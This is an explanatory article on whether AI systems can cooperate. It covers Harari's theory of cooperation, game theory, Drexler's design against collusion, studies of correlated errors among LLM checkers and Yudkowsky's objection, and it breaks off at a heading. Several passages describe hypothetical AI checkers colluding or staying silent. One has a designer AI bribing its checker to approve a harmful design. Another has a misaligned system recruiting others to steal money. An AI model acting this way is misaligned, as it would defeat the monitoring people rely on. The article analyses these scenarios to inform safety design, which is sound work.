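# Whether AI systems can cooperate with one another, and whether their limits protect people

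## What did Harari claim, and what would count as AI systems cooperating?

Cooperation between AI systems means that two or more of them act together for a shared gain. The subject belongs to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It borrows heavily from game theory, economics and biology, where researchers had already asked the same questions about people, firms and animals. It has become a practical subject because companies now run AI systems in groups, where they divide up a programming job, bargain with one another or check each other's work.

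The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, author of *Sapiens* and *Nexus*, explains human power over the planet almost entirely by cooperation. The claim that today's AI systems cannot yet cooperate with one another, and that people should hope this lasts, is also attributed to him. The two ideas fit together, because machines that cannot cooperate would lack what, in his view, made humans dominant. Whether the claim about AI is true depends a good deal on which systems and what kind of cooperation it refers to.

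A language model is an AI system trained on text that produces and acts through language. The chatbots ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. An AI agent is a language model or other AI system that acts to achieve a goal, for example by searching the web, running code or sending messages. An instance is one running copy of a model. A company can run thousands of instances of one model at once, each with its own task, so "AI systems cooperating" may refer to two rival firms' products or to a thousand copies of a single product.

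Harari uses the word "agent" more broadly than engineers do. At a London event in October 2026, excerpted in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he contrasted agents with tools. In his account, nuclear technology is a tool because people decide whether to use it to light cities or destroy them, whereas an AI system can make decisions by itself. Experiments on cooperation use the narrower engineering sense, in which an agent has a goal and some means of acting on it.

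### Harari's theory of large-scale cooperation

Harari's theory starts from a comparison in *Sapiens* between humans and chimpanzees. Neither one human nor ten has a great advantage over the same number of chimpanzees. Ten chimpanzees can patrol a territory or hunt together because each of them knows the others, but a thousand cannot. Crowding a thousand chimpanzees into a stadium would cause chaos, while a thousand humans could hold a football match there. Ants and bees also work together in enormous numbers, but rigidly and with close relatives. Harari argues that only humans cooperate flexibly in large numbers, and that only humans do so with strangers.

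He argues that shared stories make this possible. Trust between chimpanzees depends on knowing one another, and nobody can know a million others. A shared story removes the need for personal acquaintance, because strangers who recognise the same currency, law or nation can predict fairly well what the other will do. Money is his standard example. A banknote is no use as food or shelter, yet a baker will give a stranger bread for it because she expects someone else to accept it from her. It is "the only story that almost everybody believes", he told the journalist Ezra Klein (2026), in *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump's Core Delusion*. Nations work in a similar way. Harari knows hardly any of the about ten million Israelis, yet they pay taxes for one another's schools and hospitals.

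Harari uses "story" to mean something that exists only in people's minds, because they accept it, such as a company or a constitution. He does not mean a lie, but he does think that invented stories often hold groups together better than true ones, because inventing a story takes less effort than finding out the truth, and because an invented story can be as simple and flattering as its audience would like.

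In a conversation with the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Harari argued that force alone cannot explain cooperation. A ruler who builds an army by threatening soldiers needs people to carry out the threats, and those people need a reason to obey him too. If that reason is another threat, someone has to carry that one out as well, and so on without end. Some people in the chain must therefore obey because they believe in something. Harari also described banking as the manufacture of trust. A saver would never lend money to an entrepreneur she has not met, but she trusts the bank and the bank has come to trust the entrepreneur, so her money reaches the entrepreneur through the bank.

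In more recent interviews, Harari has emphasised institutions. In one covered in Business Today's *Sapiens author warns*, he argued that humans took over the planet by building banks, courts, governments and religious organisations through which millions can work together, and that any individual advantage over other animals in strength or intelligence is too small to explain their position.

This is a historian's generalisation, and it can't be tested by experiment. Many economists would give more credit to enforcement and less to belief. In their view, a stranger keeps a contract because a court can make him pay. Harari's argument about the army is a fair but partial reply, since judges and bailiffs also have to be willing to do their jobs. It shows that some participants in the system must hold the belief, but not how many, and the number matters for machines.

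### What he has said about machines

A search of English-language sources for the original statement attributed to Harari, that AI systems cannot cooperate, found no date, setting or wording. This is weak evidence about whether he said it. No such remark appears in the transcript of the Kamath conversation, in his January 2026 Davos speech, published as the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), or in *The next 50 years*, a long public interview from the following summer.

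He spoke at length on several other occasions in the second half of 2026, and the remark may come from one of them. The Economist interviewed him for its Insider programme, and Hindustan Times based *Yuval Noah Harari on the economic and political perils of AI* on that interview. He also appeared on the podcast The Rest Is Politics, which Plant Based News' *Artificial Intelligence* quotes, and on Czech Television's Hyde Park Civilization, which Antena 3 used as the source for *„Oamenii sunt vacile viitorului”* ("Humans are the cows of the future"). In November, The Humanist Review published his conversation with Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, as *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026). Until someone finds the passage, the remark is only attributed to him, and no argument should rely on its exact words.

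His documented forecasts point the other way. In a 2025 interview with WIRED, he foresaw networks of millions of AIs and a financial system in which AIs trust each other. To Kamath he described thousands or even millions of corporations that AI systems would run without any humans, buying, selling and investing with one another. The same prospect lies behind his warning against legal personhood for AIs. Those systems might pay each other in data or computing time, and would then have no use for a person's billion dollars. He compared humans to a horse being sold, which can see a piece of metal pass from one person to another but has no idea that it now has a new owner.

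By Harari's own account of markets, a market of that kind would be cooperation among strangers on a huge scale. This is consistent with the claim attributed to him if "yet" is taken literally. Someone can think that AI systems can't cooperate this way today, expect that they will be able to later, and hope to be wrong about that. Read this way, the claim is about timing, and experiments on current systems can test it.

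The claim is harder to reconcile with what he says about language. At Davos he argued that humans conquered the world by using words to get strangers to cooperate ("This was our superpower"), and that AI systems will soon use words better than people do. If language is the main thing cooperation requires, AI systems already have it. Anyone who accepts this theory but thinks AI systems cannot cooperate needs to name something else they lack.

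The most obvious thing AI systems might lack is belief. Harari told Kamath that a large organisation needs people who really believe in its story, and at Davos he noted that there is no evidence that AI systems feel anything. A system without feelings might recite a national anthem perfectly and never make a sacrifice for the nation. But in Harari's own favourite example, the baker only needs to expect that others will accept her banknote, and a program that accepts payment on the same expectation does its part in the exchange just as well. In his theory, the story makes strangers predictable to each other. If AI systems can become predictable to each other in some way, it is not clear what belief would add. Perhaps the best answer is loyalty in a crisis, when there is no longer any expectation of payment, though this applies more to armies than to markets.

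Another passage in the Davos speech is in tension with the claim. Harari retold the legend of the king of the Britons who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries won, noticed that their employers were weak and disunited, and took the country. He offered this as a warning to leaders who want AI to fight their wars. But the mercenaries could take Britain only because they acted together. The warning therefore applies to AI only if AI systems can cooperate or if one of them could be strong enough to take over alone.

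At the London event, Harari leaned towards intelligence as the source of power, arguing that there is no known case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. His theory of history instead attributes human power to cooperation. If that theory is right, isolated machines, however clever, are in something like the position of isolated humans, and the hope makes sense. But if superior intelligence is enough for control, it matters much less whether the machines can work together.

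### Coordination, cooperation and collusion

The everyday meaning of "cooperate" is too broad to test. Coordination means making several agents' actions fit together, whatever their interests. Drivers coordinate when they all keep to the same side of the road. Even two drivers racing for the same parking space do this, because switching sides would immediately hurt them.

Cooperation means acting for a joint gain, including when each agent could do better by not doing its part. Four flatmates who take turns cleaning the kitchen are cooperating. They all prefer a clean kitchen to a dirty one, but each would be better off if the other three did the cleaning. The temptation to skip a turn makes this harder than driving on the correct side of the road, where no driver gains by switching sides. Game theorists call situations in which interests partly agree and partly conflict "mixed-motive".

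Collusion is cooperation among agents that harms people who rely on those agents to act separately. For example, the owners of the only two petrol stations in a town might agree to keep their prices high. They are cooperating, since each gives up the chance to undercut the other, but they harm the town's drivers, who were counting on them to compete. An accountant who goes easy on the firm she audits is a similar case. Collusion takes the same skills as other cooperation and differs only in its effect on people outside the group. So evidence that AI agents can cooperate is also some evidence that they could collude, though whether they would is a separate question.

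Similar behaviour is not enough for any of the three, because it can come from a shared cause. When it starts to rain, everyone in a square opens an umbrella at about the same moment without coordinating. This matters far more for AI systems than for people, since a thousand instances of one model have the same training and will often respond to the same situation in the same way. When several systems go wrong in the same way at the same time because they share a cause, it is called a correlated failure. It can do as much damage as a conspiracy, and it requires no cooperation. To show that agents are acting together, an experimenter has to show that each one responds to what the others do, for instance by cutting the messages between them and checking whether the joint result disappears.

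These definitions deliberately leave out feelings, friendship and any conscious intention to help. Nobody has a reliable way to check an AI system for these, whereas its actions and their results are observable. The definitions therefore count some behaviour as cooperation that Harari might not, such as two programs keeping a bargain because their developers built them to do so.

### The prisoner's dilemma

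The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of the temptation in the flatmates' kitchen. Its name comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately, but a trade between strangers has the same structure and is closer to Harari's concerns. Ann and Ben have agreed to swap goods in closed bags. They will meet only once, and neither can look inside the other's bag before the exchange. Each can fill the bag as promised, which game theorists call cooperating, or hand over an empty one, which they call defecting. The points in the table measure how good each result is for Ann and Ben, with Ann's points first.

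| | Ben fills his bag | Ben's bag is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Ann fills her bag | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ann's bag is empty | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben fills his bag, Ann gets 3 points for an honest swap and 5 for cheating. If he leaves it empty, she gets 0 for giving her goods away for nothing and 1 for keeping them. Cheating is better for her in both cases, so she does not need to guess what Ben will do. The table is symmetrical, so the same reasoning applies to Ben. Both bring empty bags and get 1 point each, although an honest swap would have given them 3 each.

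Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. If both players are honest, either can move from 3 points to 5 by cheating. If only one cheats, the other can move from 0 to 1 by cheating too. If both cheat, a player who alone switched to honesty would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual defection also gives the pair their lowest combined score, 2 points, compared with 6 when both are honest and 5 when only one cheats.

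Talking beforehand does not solve the problem by itself, because Ann's promise to fill her bag does not change the payoffs in the table. Changing the payoffs can solve it. Suppose a court imposes a 3-point fine on anyone who hands over an empty bag. Cheating an honest partner now yields 2 instead of 5, and cheating a cheat yields −2 instead of 1. Filling the bag still yields 3 and 0, so honesty is now the better choice whatever the other does. Any fine of more than 2 points is enough. The same arithmetic gives a precise meaning to Harari's shared stories. If Ann and Ben both belong to a religion that makes cheating so shameful that it feels at least as bad as a three-point fine, they will trade honestly without a court.

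The dilemma is a convenient test for AI agents, but the results are somewhat hard to interpret. Experimenters usually describe the game to a language model and tell it that its aim is to collect points, but nothing happens to the model if it ends up with none. The model has also learned from many texts about the game, including some that praise cooperation, so a cooperative move may reflect familiarity with the game more than willingness to give up a gain. Results are more informative when the game is disguised, or when the agent's task gives it a real reason to defect, as when its job is to make as much money as possible for its owner.

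### Four claims in place of one

"AI systems cannot cooperate" can mean several things, some of which may be true and others false. In the least demanding sense of cooperation, it means that AI systems cannot work as a team even when they all have the same goal and none gains by shirking. Ten chimpanzees can cooperate in this sense. A fair test for AI agents compares a group with a single agent given the same total computing budget, since ten agents might otherwise beat one only because they had ten times the resources. Success would refute the bluntest form of the claim, but it would show little about whether AI systems are dangerous, because people choose the goal and assign the roles in such a team.

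Another reading is that AI systems cannot cooperate when their interests conflict. The agents would then face something like the table above, perhaps because one buys for one company and another sells for a competitor. Agents that give up an individual advantage for a joint one, with partners who could exploit them, would be evidence against this claim. An agent that cooperates with everyone would be poor evidence, because a single cheat could take everything it has, and unconditional cooperation does not last long among agents that differ. Colluding on prices, as in the petrol station example, is also cooperation between agents with conflicting interests.

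Whether AI systems cooperate without being asked is a separate question from whether they can cooperate, since an agent might cooperate well when instructed to but never start on its own. Laboratory games cannot settle this question, because the experimenter has already told the agents that there are other players and what the choices are. The relevant evidence comes from agents that were given some other job and began helping each other while doing it. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has documented agents that gave up their own chance of completing a task for the benefit of the group. Whether such cases count as unprompted cooperation depends largely on what the agents' instructions were.

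The reading closest to Harari's theory is that AI systems cannot cooperate in very large numbers. Size alone is a poor test of this, because a single controlling program can hand out work to a thousand instances of one model. Such a group is rigid, centrally arranged and made up of near-identical members, more like an ant colony than a market. To match what Harari says humans do, a large population of agents would have to include different models from different developers, with no one directing the whole. They would have to deal with unfamiliar agents, maintain among themselves a shared arrangement such as a currency, a set of rules or a way of punishing cheats, and change it when it stopped working.

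## Why might people be safer if AI systems cannot cooperate?

Many of the worst things people do to one another require a large number of participants. A dictator needs soldiers who will fire, clerks who will keep the lists and engineers who will keep the power on, and he fails if most of them refuse. If AI systems could not cooperate, people would have similar protection against them. This protection is the safety buffer, and the hope attributed to Harari is in effect that it will last.

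### The argument step by step

A misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, can do less harm if other systems do not help it. For example, a misaligned system that answers letters for a bank could send misleading letters by itself. To take money on a large scale, it would also need help from the systems that approve payments, control access to the bank's computers and look for fraud. If those systems do their own jobs and ignore its requests, the damage stays small.

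Some serious harms don't require cooperation. A computer worm copies itself from machine to machine without accomplices, and a system that helped one person make a dangerous germ could do enormous damage without help from other systems. It is also unclear how many participants to count when a company can run ten thousand instances of one model. If that model is misaligned, it may already have a workforce that a human conspirator would spend years recruiting, and the danger then depends on whether the instances act together.

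A misaligned system that acts alone is easier to stop. For example, a bank could switch off the AI system that writes its letters and keep its other systems running. This works only if somebody notices the problem in time and the bank can manage without the faulty system. If all the bank's systems went wrong on the same day, it would have to close in order to switch them all off.

People find it harder to notice sabotage by AI systems as those systems become more capable than they are. Few managers could find a trap hidden in a million lines of code. Another AI system might find it and point it out, and the manager would then only have to follow the explanation. AI systems that don't cooperate can therefore check one another where people can't. People's safety depends more on these checks as AI becomes more capable, and the checks are worthless if the checker stays silent to protect another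 system.

Harari's version of the argument relies on AI systems being unable to cooperate, which is a weak safeguard while companies are trying to sell teams of agents that work well together. Another approach is to assume that AI systems may be able to cooperate, and to try to arrange their work so that they would not benefit from conspiring against people.

### Drexler's case against collusion

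Eric Drexler, an engineer who did early work on nanotechnology, made this argument in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He returned to it in a 2022 essay, *Applying superintelligence without collusion*, and adapted the original text in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). Drexler recalls that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, urged him to publish the idea around 1990.

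Drexler wants people to be able to use AI systems far more capable than themselves without having to trust any one of them. His scheme divides each large project among many systems. Some compete to propose plans, and others compete to find faults in them. People use this advice to choose a plan. Specialised agents then carry out small steps on a budget and a schedule, while separate systems monitor the work and report to people. Any of these systems might be untrustworthy. The scheme fails if they collude, for instance if a proposer offers a harmful plan and all the critics let it pass.

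Whether they would do so depends, in Drexler's view, on conditions that designers can choose.

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| few systems take part | many systems take part |
| it succeeds even if some refuse | a single refusal ruins it |
| the systems have similar histories and aims | their histories differ and their aims conflict |
| any two of them can exchange information | information flows only through limited channels |
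| they meet repeatedly and can observe each other's actions | each decides once and observes little |
| all of them know that these conditions hold | they lack shared knowledge of their situation |

Adding AI critics gives people more protection only if the critics differ, and it helps most when one critic's refusal is enough to expose a harmful secret. Suppose each critic has a 95% chance of keeping such a secret and decides independently. Ten critics would all keep it about 60% of the time, and a hundred would do so about 0.6% of the time. But if the hundred critics are copies that always decide alike, they would keep the secret 95% of the time, the same as a single critic would.

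Limiting AI systems to single decisions makes collusion harder, because collusion usually involves doing a favour and getting one back later. If an AI reviewer approves another system's bad plan, it can benefit later only if the same systems interact again and can tell who did what. A system that answers one question and keeps no memory of it cannot seek a favour in return.

Drexler argues that these precautions add little burden, since developers have ordinary reasons to want them. Competing proposals lead to better answers, varied critics catch more mistakes, and a system with few connections between its parts is easier to manage. He concludes that the familiar claim that advanced AI systems would inevitably collude is "ill-founded".

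The market does not obviously favour variety, though. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that agents that deal with each other often run on the same family of models, partly because users choose among the few most capable ones. Drexler also had in mind systems that answer questions and receive only the information their developers choose. Many of today's agents work for hours, keep notes and send each other messages. His reasoning can still apply to them, but developers would have to give up some of what makes them useful.

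### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose five checkers examine the same piece of work, and each misses a serious problem 10% of the time. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, and four of the checkers add nothing.

Real checkers are likely to fall somewhere in between. Suppose that a common cause, such as a gap in the texts they all learned from, operates in 20% of cases and makes the five behave like a single checker. In the other 80% they remain independent. The chance that all five miss the problem is then

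0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.00001 = 0.020008,

or about 2%. That is 2,000 times the figure for independent checkers, although the common cause is absent four times out of five.

| Number of checkers | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a common cause in 20% of cases | All miss, if they fail as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.08% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0008% | 10% |
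| 10 | 0.00000001% | just over 2% | 10% |

With the common cause, a second checker helps a great deal, a third helps a little, and any more make almost no difference. The only way to get below 2% is to make the common cause rarer or the individual checkers better.

This is correlated failure, and it can happen without collusion. Even if Harari's hope came true, AI systems would be good checks on one another only if they also made different mistakes.

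### How alike are the errors of real models?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models, this happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies.

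In the same study, models that graded other models' answers gave weaker models too much credit, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have made the same mistake. This is the failure that matters for the safety buffer, and it occurred even though the graders had no motive to help the models they graded.

Some wrong answers attract many models, so two models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than if they picked at random. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allowed for this by estimating how attractive each wrong answer was to other models. Across 38 models and ten sets of test questions, pairs still agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

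They also used a file-compression program to measure how differently the models write. Two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the greatest possible agreement, excess agreement averaged 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 among those with the most different. Differences in the meaning of what the models wrote had almost no such effect. Choosing models that write differently therefore seems to help, but even the pairs that differed most shared errors.

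Buying from several companies is a cruder way to get variety. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI systems that write and test software, cites a study in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another study it cites, combining models brought less than half the improvement that would have occurred if their errors had been independent. Both results fit the middle column of the table better than either extreme.

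Errors in numerical answers are also strongly correlated. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of 15 small models on rough-estimate questions had an average correlation of 0.83 between models, or about 0.65 when a few extreme questions counted for less. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 among AI forecasters and estimated that consulting three of them is worth about as much as consulting 1.3 independent forecasters. By the usual formula, the average of k equally good forecasters whose errors have correlation r is worth k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent forecasters. This gives about 1.2 for three AI forecasters, and 1.3 is the most that any number of them could be worth.

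The harm from shared errors also depends on how people combine the models' answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. This is little use in an exam, because nobody knows in advance which model to believe. It is more useful in a safety check, where one alarm may be enough to make a person look more closely. But responding to every alarm also means more false alarms. If each of 15 independent checkers wrongly objected to 5% of harmless work, at least one would object to more than half of it.

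Multiple-choice tests make the "at least one" figure look better than it is, because with enough models, one will guess correctly. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 52 models on 130 multiple-choice science questions, and at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the answer options, every model failed the same ten of the 79 questions that could be fully marked, or 12.7%. Finding a hidden fault in a plan is more like the version without options, because the checker isn't given a list of possible faults.

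Chen's largest test used 67 models from 21 companies and other developers. All of them failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. On a set of 63 hard programming problems, 18 models all failed the same five, or 7.9%. These counts are small, so the percentages are rough, and an error in an answer key would also make every model appear to fail. Even so, if dozens of models failed independently, we would expect far fewer problems that all of them failed.

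Chen describes such a pool with a formula much like the arithmetic above. If all m models fail together on a fraction π of questions, and otherwise each fails independently with probability α, then the rate at which all of them fail is

π + (1 − π)αᵐ.

As m grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the rate approaches π, which is 2% in the example of the five checkers.

Most studies report only how similar the errors of two models are, and Chen shows that this is not enough to determine π. Suppose that three checkers each miss half of all problems, and that any two of them both miss a quarter. If the checkers are independent, all three miss 12.5% of problems. But the individual and pairwise figures would be the same if each problem got past either exactly one checker or all three, with the four possible patterns equally common, and then all three would miss 25%. They would also be the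 same if each problem got past either exactly two checkers or none, again with equally common patterns, and then no problem would get past all three. On the mathematics problems, a standard statistical model based on pairs predicted that all 67 models would fail together about 2.1% of the time, less than half the rate Chen observed.

Using different models still works better than asking one model repeatedly. When Chen drew several answers from the best single model, their errors had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 among six different models of similar accuracy. But all these measurements come from questions with known answers, so they are only a rough guide to how often models miss the same deliberate deception.

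### Yudkowsky's objection

Shared blind spots weaken the safety buffer by accident, but Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that sufficiently advanced AI systems would defeat it deliberately. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for more than two decades, imagines 20 superintelligent systems with different aims. He thinks the natural outcome is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

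One argument is that AI systems able to cooperate could make agreements that people cannot join. A promise is useful only if the other side has reason to believe it. People depend on reputation, courts and long acquaintance for this, and none of these is completely reliable. An AI system is a program, so a capable enough reader might be able to work out from its code, or even from an estimate of what the code probably contains, whether it will keep its promise. People could not do this with a superintelligent system, so they would be left out of the agreement.

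In Yudkowsky's example, people have one AI system design a very small machine and another check the design. Secretly, the designer wants to turn the universe into staples and the checker wants to turn it into paperclips. People chose systems with different aims to make collusion unlikely. But the designer can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its design. If the checker can verify this commitment, it gets half a universe of paperclips by approving the design and none by reporting the designer.

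He adds a version that does not require one system to read the other's mind. The designer could hide code for a new AI inside the machine, and that AI would divide the universe between the designer and the checker. The checker would only have to understand the design, which is already its job.

Conflicting aims may not be enough to prevent cooperation. A system that makes staples and one that makes paperclips compete for the same metal, but both prefer half of it to nothing, so they have something to trade. Two chess programs have nothing to trade within a game, because whatever helps one hurts the other equally. Designers would have to give a system and its checker aims that are just as exactly opposed, and present training methods do not allow such precise control.

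*A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supports Yudkowsky's conclusion with an analogy. The leader of a tribe tries to play two rival industrial nations off against each other. The nations communicate better with each other than with the tribe, so they see through the scheme and exploit him together. The analogy leaves out an advantage that people have over the tribal leader. Developers build the AI systems and can try to limit the messages that pass between them, while the leader had no such control over the nations. Limited communication is one of the conditions on Drexler's list.

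Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree largely because they are discussing different systems. Drexler expects that people can get superhuman work from many specialised systems with limited information. Yudkowsky expects some systems to become general and capable enough to understand their whole situation, including the purpose of any restrictions, and to find an agreement that their designers had not foreseen. But he says that minds at the human level cannot verify another system's commitments, so his objection concerns a possible future and applies little to the models of 2026. Whether that future could come about depends partly on theory about programs that read each other's code.

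### Programs that read each other's code

Mutual cheating is no longer the only stable outcome of the prisoner's dilemma if the players submit computer programs that can read each other's code before choosing for them. In 2004, the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of such programs a "program equilibrium" if neither player could gain by replacing their own.

The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) and trace it to work by J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee in the 1980s. Suppose that Ann and Ben, the traders from the previous section, both submit this program. The texts match, so both bags are full and each trader gets 3 points. If Ben submits anything else, the texts differ and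 Ann's program leaves her bag empty, so Ben gets at most 1 point. The same is true for Ann, so neither trader has a reason to switch.

Ann and Ben need no court or reputation to cooperate, and they need never meet again. Ann's code can replace a promise because Ben can see what her program will do and she cannot change it afterwards. But the rule breaks very easily. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, if a programmer added an irrelevant comment to one copy, the two programs would defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues expect a population of such programs to resemble a war between cliques.

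If two programs each try to simulate the other and copy its choice, neither will ever finish, because each simulated program must in turn simulate the other.

Barasz and colleagues avoid the loop with a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. If the rules of proof are sound, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so nobody can exploit it. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. It seems just as possible that both find no proof and defect as that both cooperate.

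Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in the 1950s, applied to the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

1. If there is a proof of P, FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes P true.
2. Step 1 follows from FairBot's code, so the formal system can itself prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
3. Löb's theorem states that a formal system able to prove such a sentence can also prove P.
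4. A proof of P therefore exists. Both programs find it, and both cooperate.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) works through the same derivation and confirms that a pair of FairBots is a Nash equilibrium. Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot does not need an identical partner. FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate because their cooperation depends on what each program provably does.

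FairBot's one weakness is that it cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, when it could exploit them. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to exploit such programs. Before cooperating, PrudentBot also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It therefore cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but not with a program that cooperates with everyone. AI systems that reason this way might likewise cooperate with each other while exploiting people who cooperate unconditionally.

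These results assume that each program can read the other's real code, that the code lends itself to formal proof, and that there is enough computing power to find the proof. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* relaxes the last assumption by extending the result to programs with limited resources, but present neural networks do not meet the other two. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical settings, called weights, and nobody knows how to prove from them what the model will do in a new situation. Giving each network full access to the other's weights is also impractical. *Similarity-based Cooperative Equilibrium* (Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) notes that at least one network would have to take in another with at least as many weights as itself, whereas successful networks are usually far larger than their inputs.

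CliqueBot's rule is easier to satisfy in principle, since any computer can check whether two files are identical. But a model does not normally have access to its own weights or its partner's, and the same weights behave differently under different instructions. Two language models could avoid having to read each other's neural networks if each wrote a short conventional program, gave it control of one decision and let the other model inspect it. The theory would then apply to the programs, provided that both models could be sure the programs really made the decision. This might allow narrow agreements long before anyone can verify a whole model's intentions.

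### Cooperation between similar agents

AI systems may not need full access to each other's code to cooperate. Oesterheld and colleagues studied agents that see only a number measuring how different they are from each other. In their example of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each side chooses a threshold in advance, and its agent cooperates if the reported difference is no greater than that threshold. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1.

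If both sides choose a threshold of 1, the gap is zero and the report never exceeds 1, so both agents always cooperate and get 3 points. If one side tries to cheat by lowering its threshold to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1. The cheat's agent then cooperates only when the random error is at most 0.8, so it defects 20% of the time, which adds 0.2 points on average. But the larger gap also makes the honest side's agent defect 10% of the time, which loses the cheat 0.3 points on average. The cheat ends up with 2.9 points instead of 3, because making its agent less cooperative also makes the two agents look less similar.

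Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure, a single number for how different the agents are can support every cooperative outcome that full access to their code would support. However, the number must be accurate and reflect how the agents make the decision at hand. Present networks can easily use such a number but lack a trustworthy source for it. A third party could provide it, or agents might be able to see that they came from the same developer.

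When Oesterheld and colleagues started two simple networks from random settings and let each adapt to the other, both generally ended up defecting. The networks partially cooperated after the researchers first trained them to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents.

Language models are already heavily trained, and some respond to similarity without further preparation. Kundu and colleagues tested nine models in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, telling each how similar it was to the other player on a scale from 0 to 100%. When similarity wasn't mentioned, all except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When given a score, six of the nine never cooperated at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score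 of 80%, but never at higher scores.

The models' written reasoning suggests that most of them cooperated out of self-interest. Many treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. The best move then depends on what the other player does otherwise. With the payoffs from Ann and Ben's trade, an agent should cooperate when the score is above one third if it expects a non-matching partner to defect, but only when the score is above five sevenths, or about 71%, if it expects that partner to do the opposite of what it does.

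Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Under causal decision theory, a player should defect even against an exact copy, because one player's choice does not cause the other's. Under evidential decision theory, the player should cooperate, because cooperating is strong evidence that the copy is doing the same. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason in the causal way. Kundu and colleagues also cite an evaluation by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which more capable models expressed attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory. If those attitudes carry over into behaviour, copies of future models may cooperate more readily than copies of present ones.

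The experiment differs considerably from a real conspiracy. The researchers told the models the score, had them play for points, and took only ten samples of each decision. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded even to scores computed from random noise, so a dishonest partner could have exploited them by reporting a high number.

Still, some of Drexler's precautions, such as limiting communication between systems or giving each only one decision, would not be enough to stop this kind of cooperation. Two copies that reason alike can cooperate without exchanging messages or meeting again to repay a favour. Making the systems different would be enough, and would also remedy shared errors, but a market dominated by a few models makes this the hardest condition to meet.

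A larger number of agents may offer people some protection when the agents are similar but not identical. In the theory that Kundu and colleagues propose, each agent expects any other to change its strategy in the same way with probability b. They prove that n such agents in a stable arrangement can fall short of the best common result by at most a fraction 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ of the range between the best and worst payoffs. With b at 95%, the possible shortfall is 5% of the range for two agents and 62% for twenty. These figures are upper limits, and the actual shortfall could be smaller, but their experiments also found less cooperation when more than two players took part. For exact copies, b is 1 and the possible shortfall is zero however many there are. Such copies would need the same model, surrounding software and instructions, which Kundu and colleagues consider rare in practice.

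## How well do AI agents work together on a shared task?

Cooperation is easiest when agents share a goal, but they can still get in each other's way. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs both want it to arrive undamaged, but they need to agree on who walks backwards and when to turn. How well AI agents coordinate depends on their training, the task, and how much people have already arranged for them.

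### Game-playing teams

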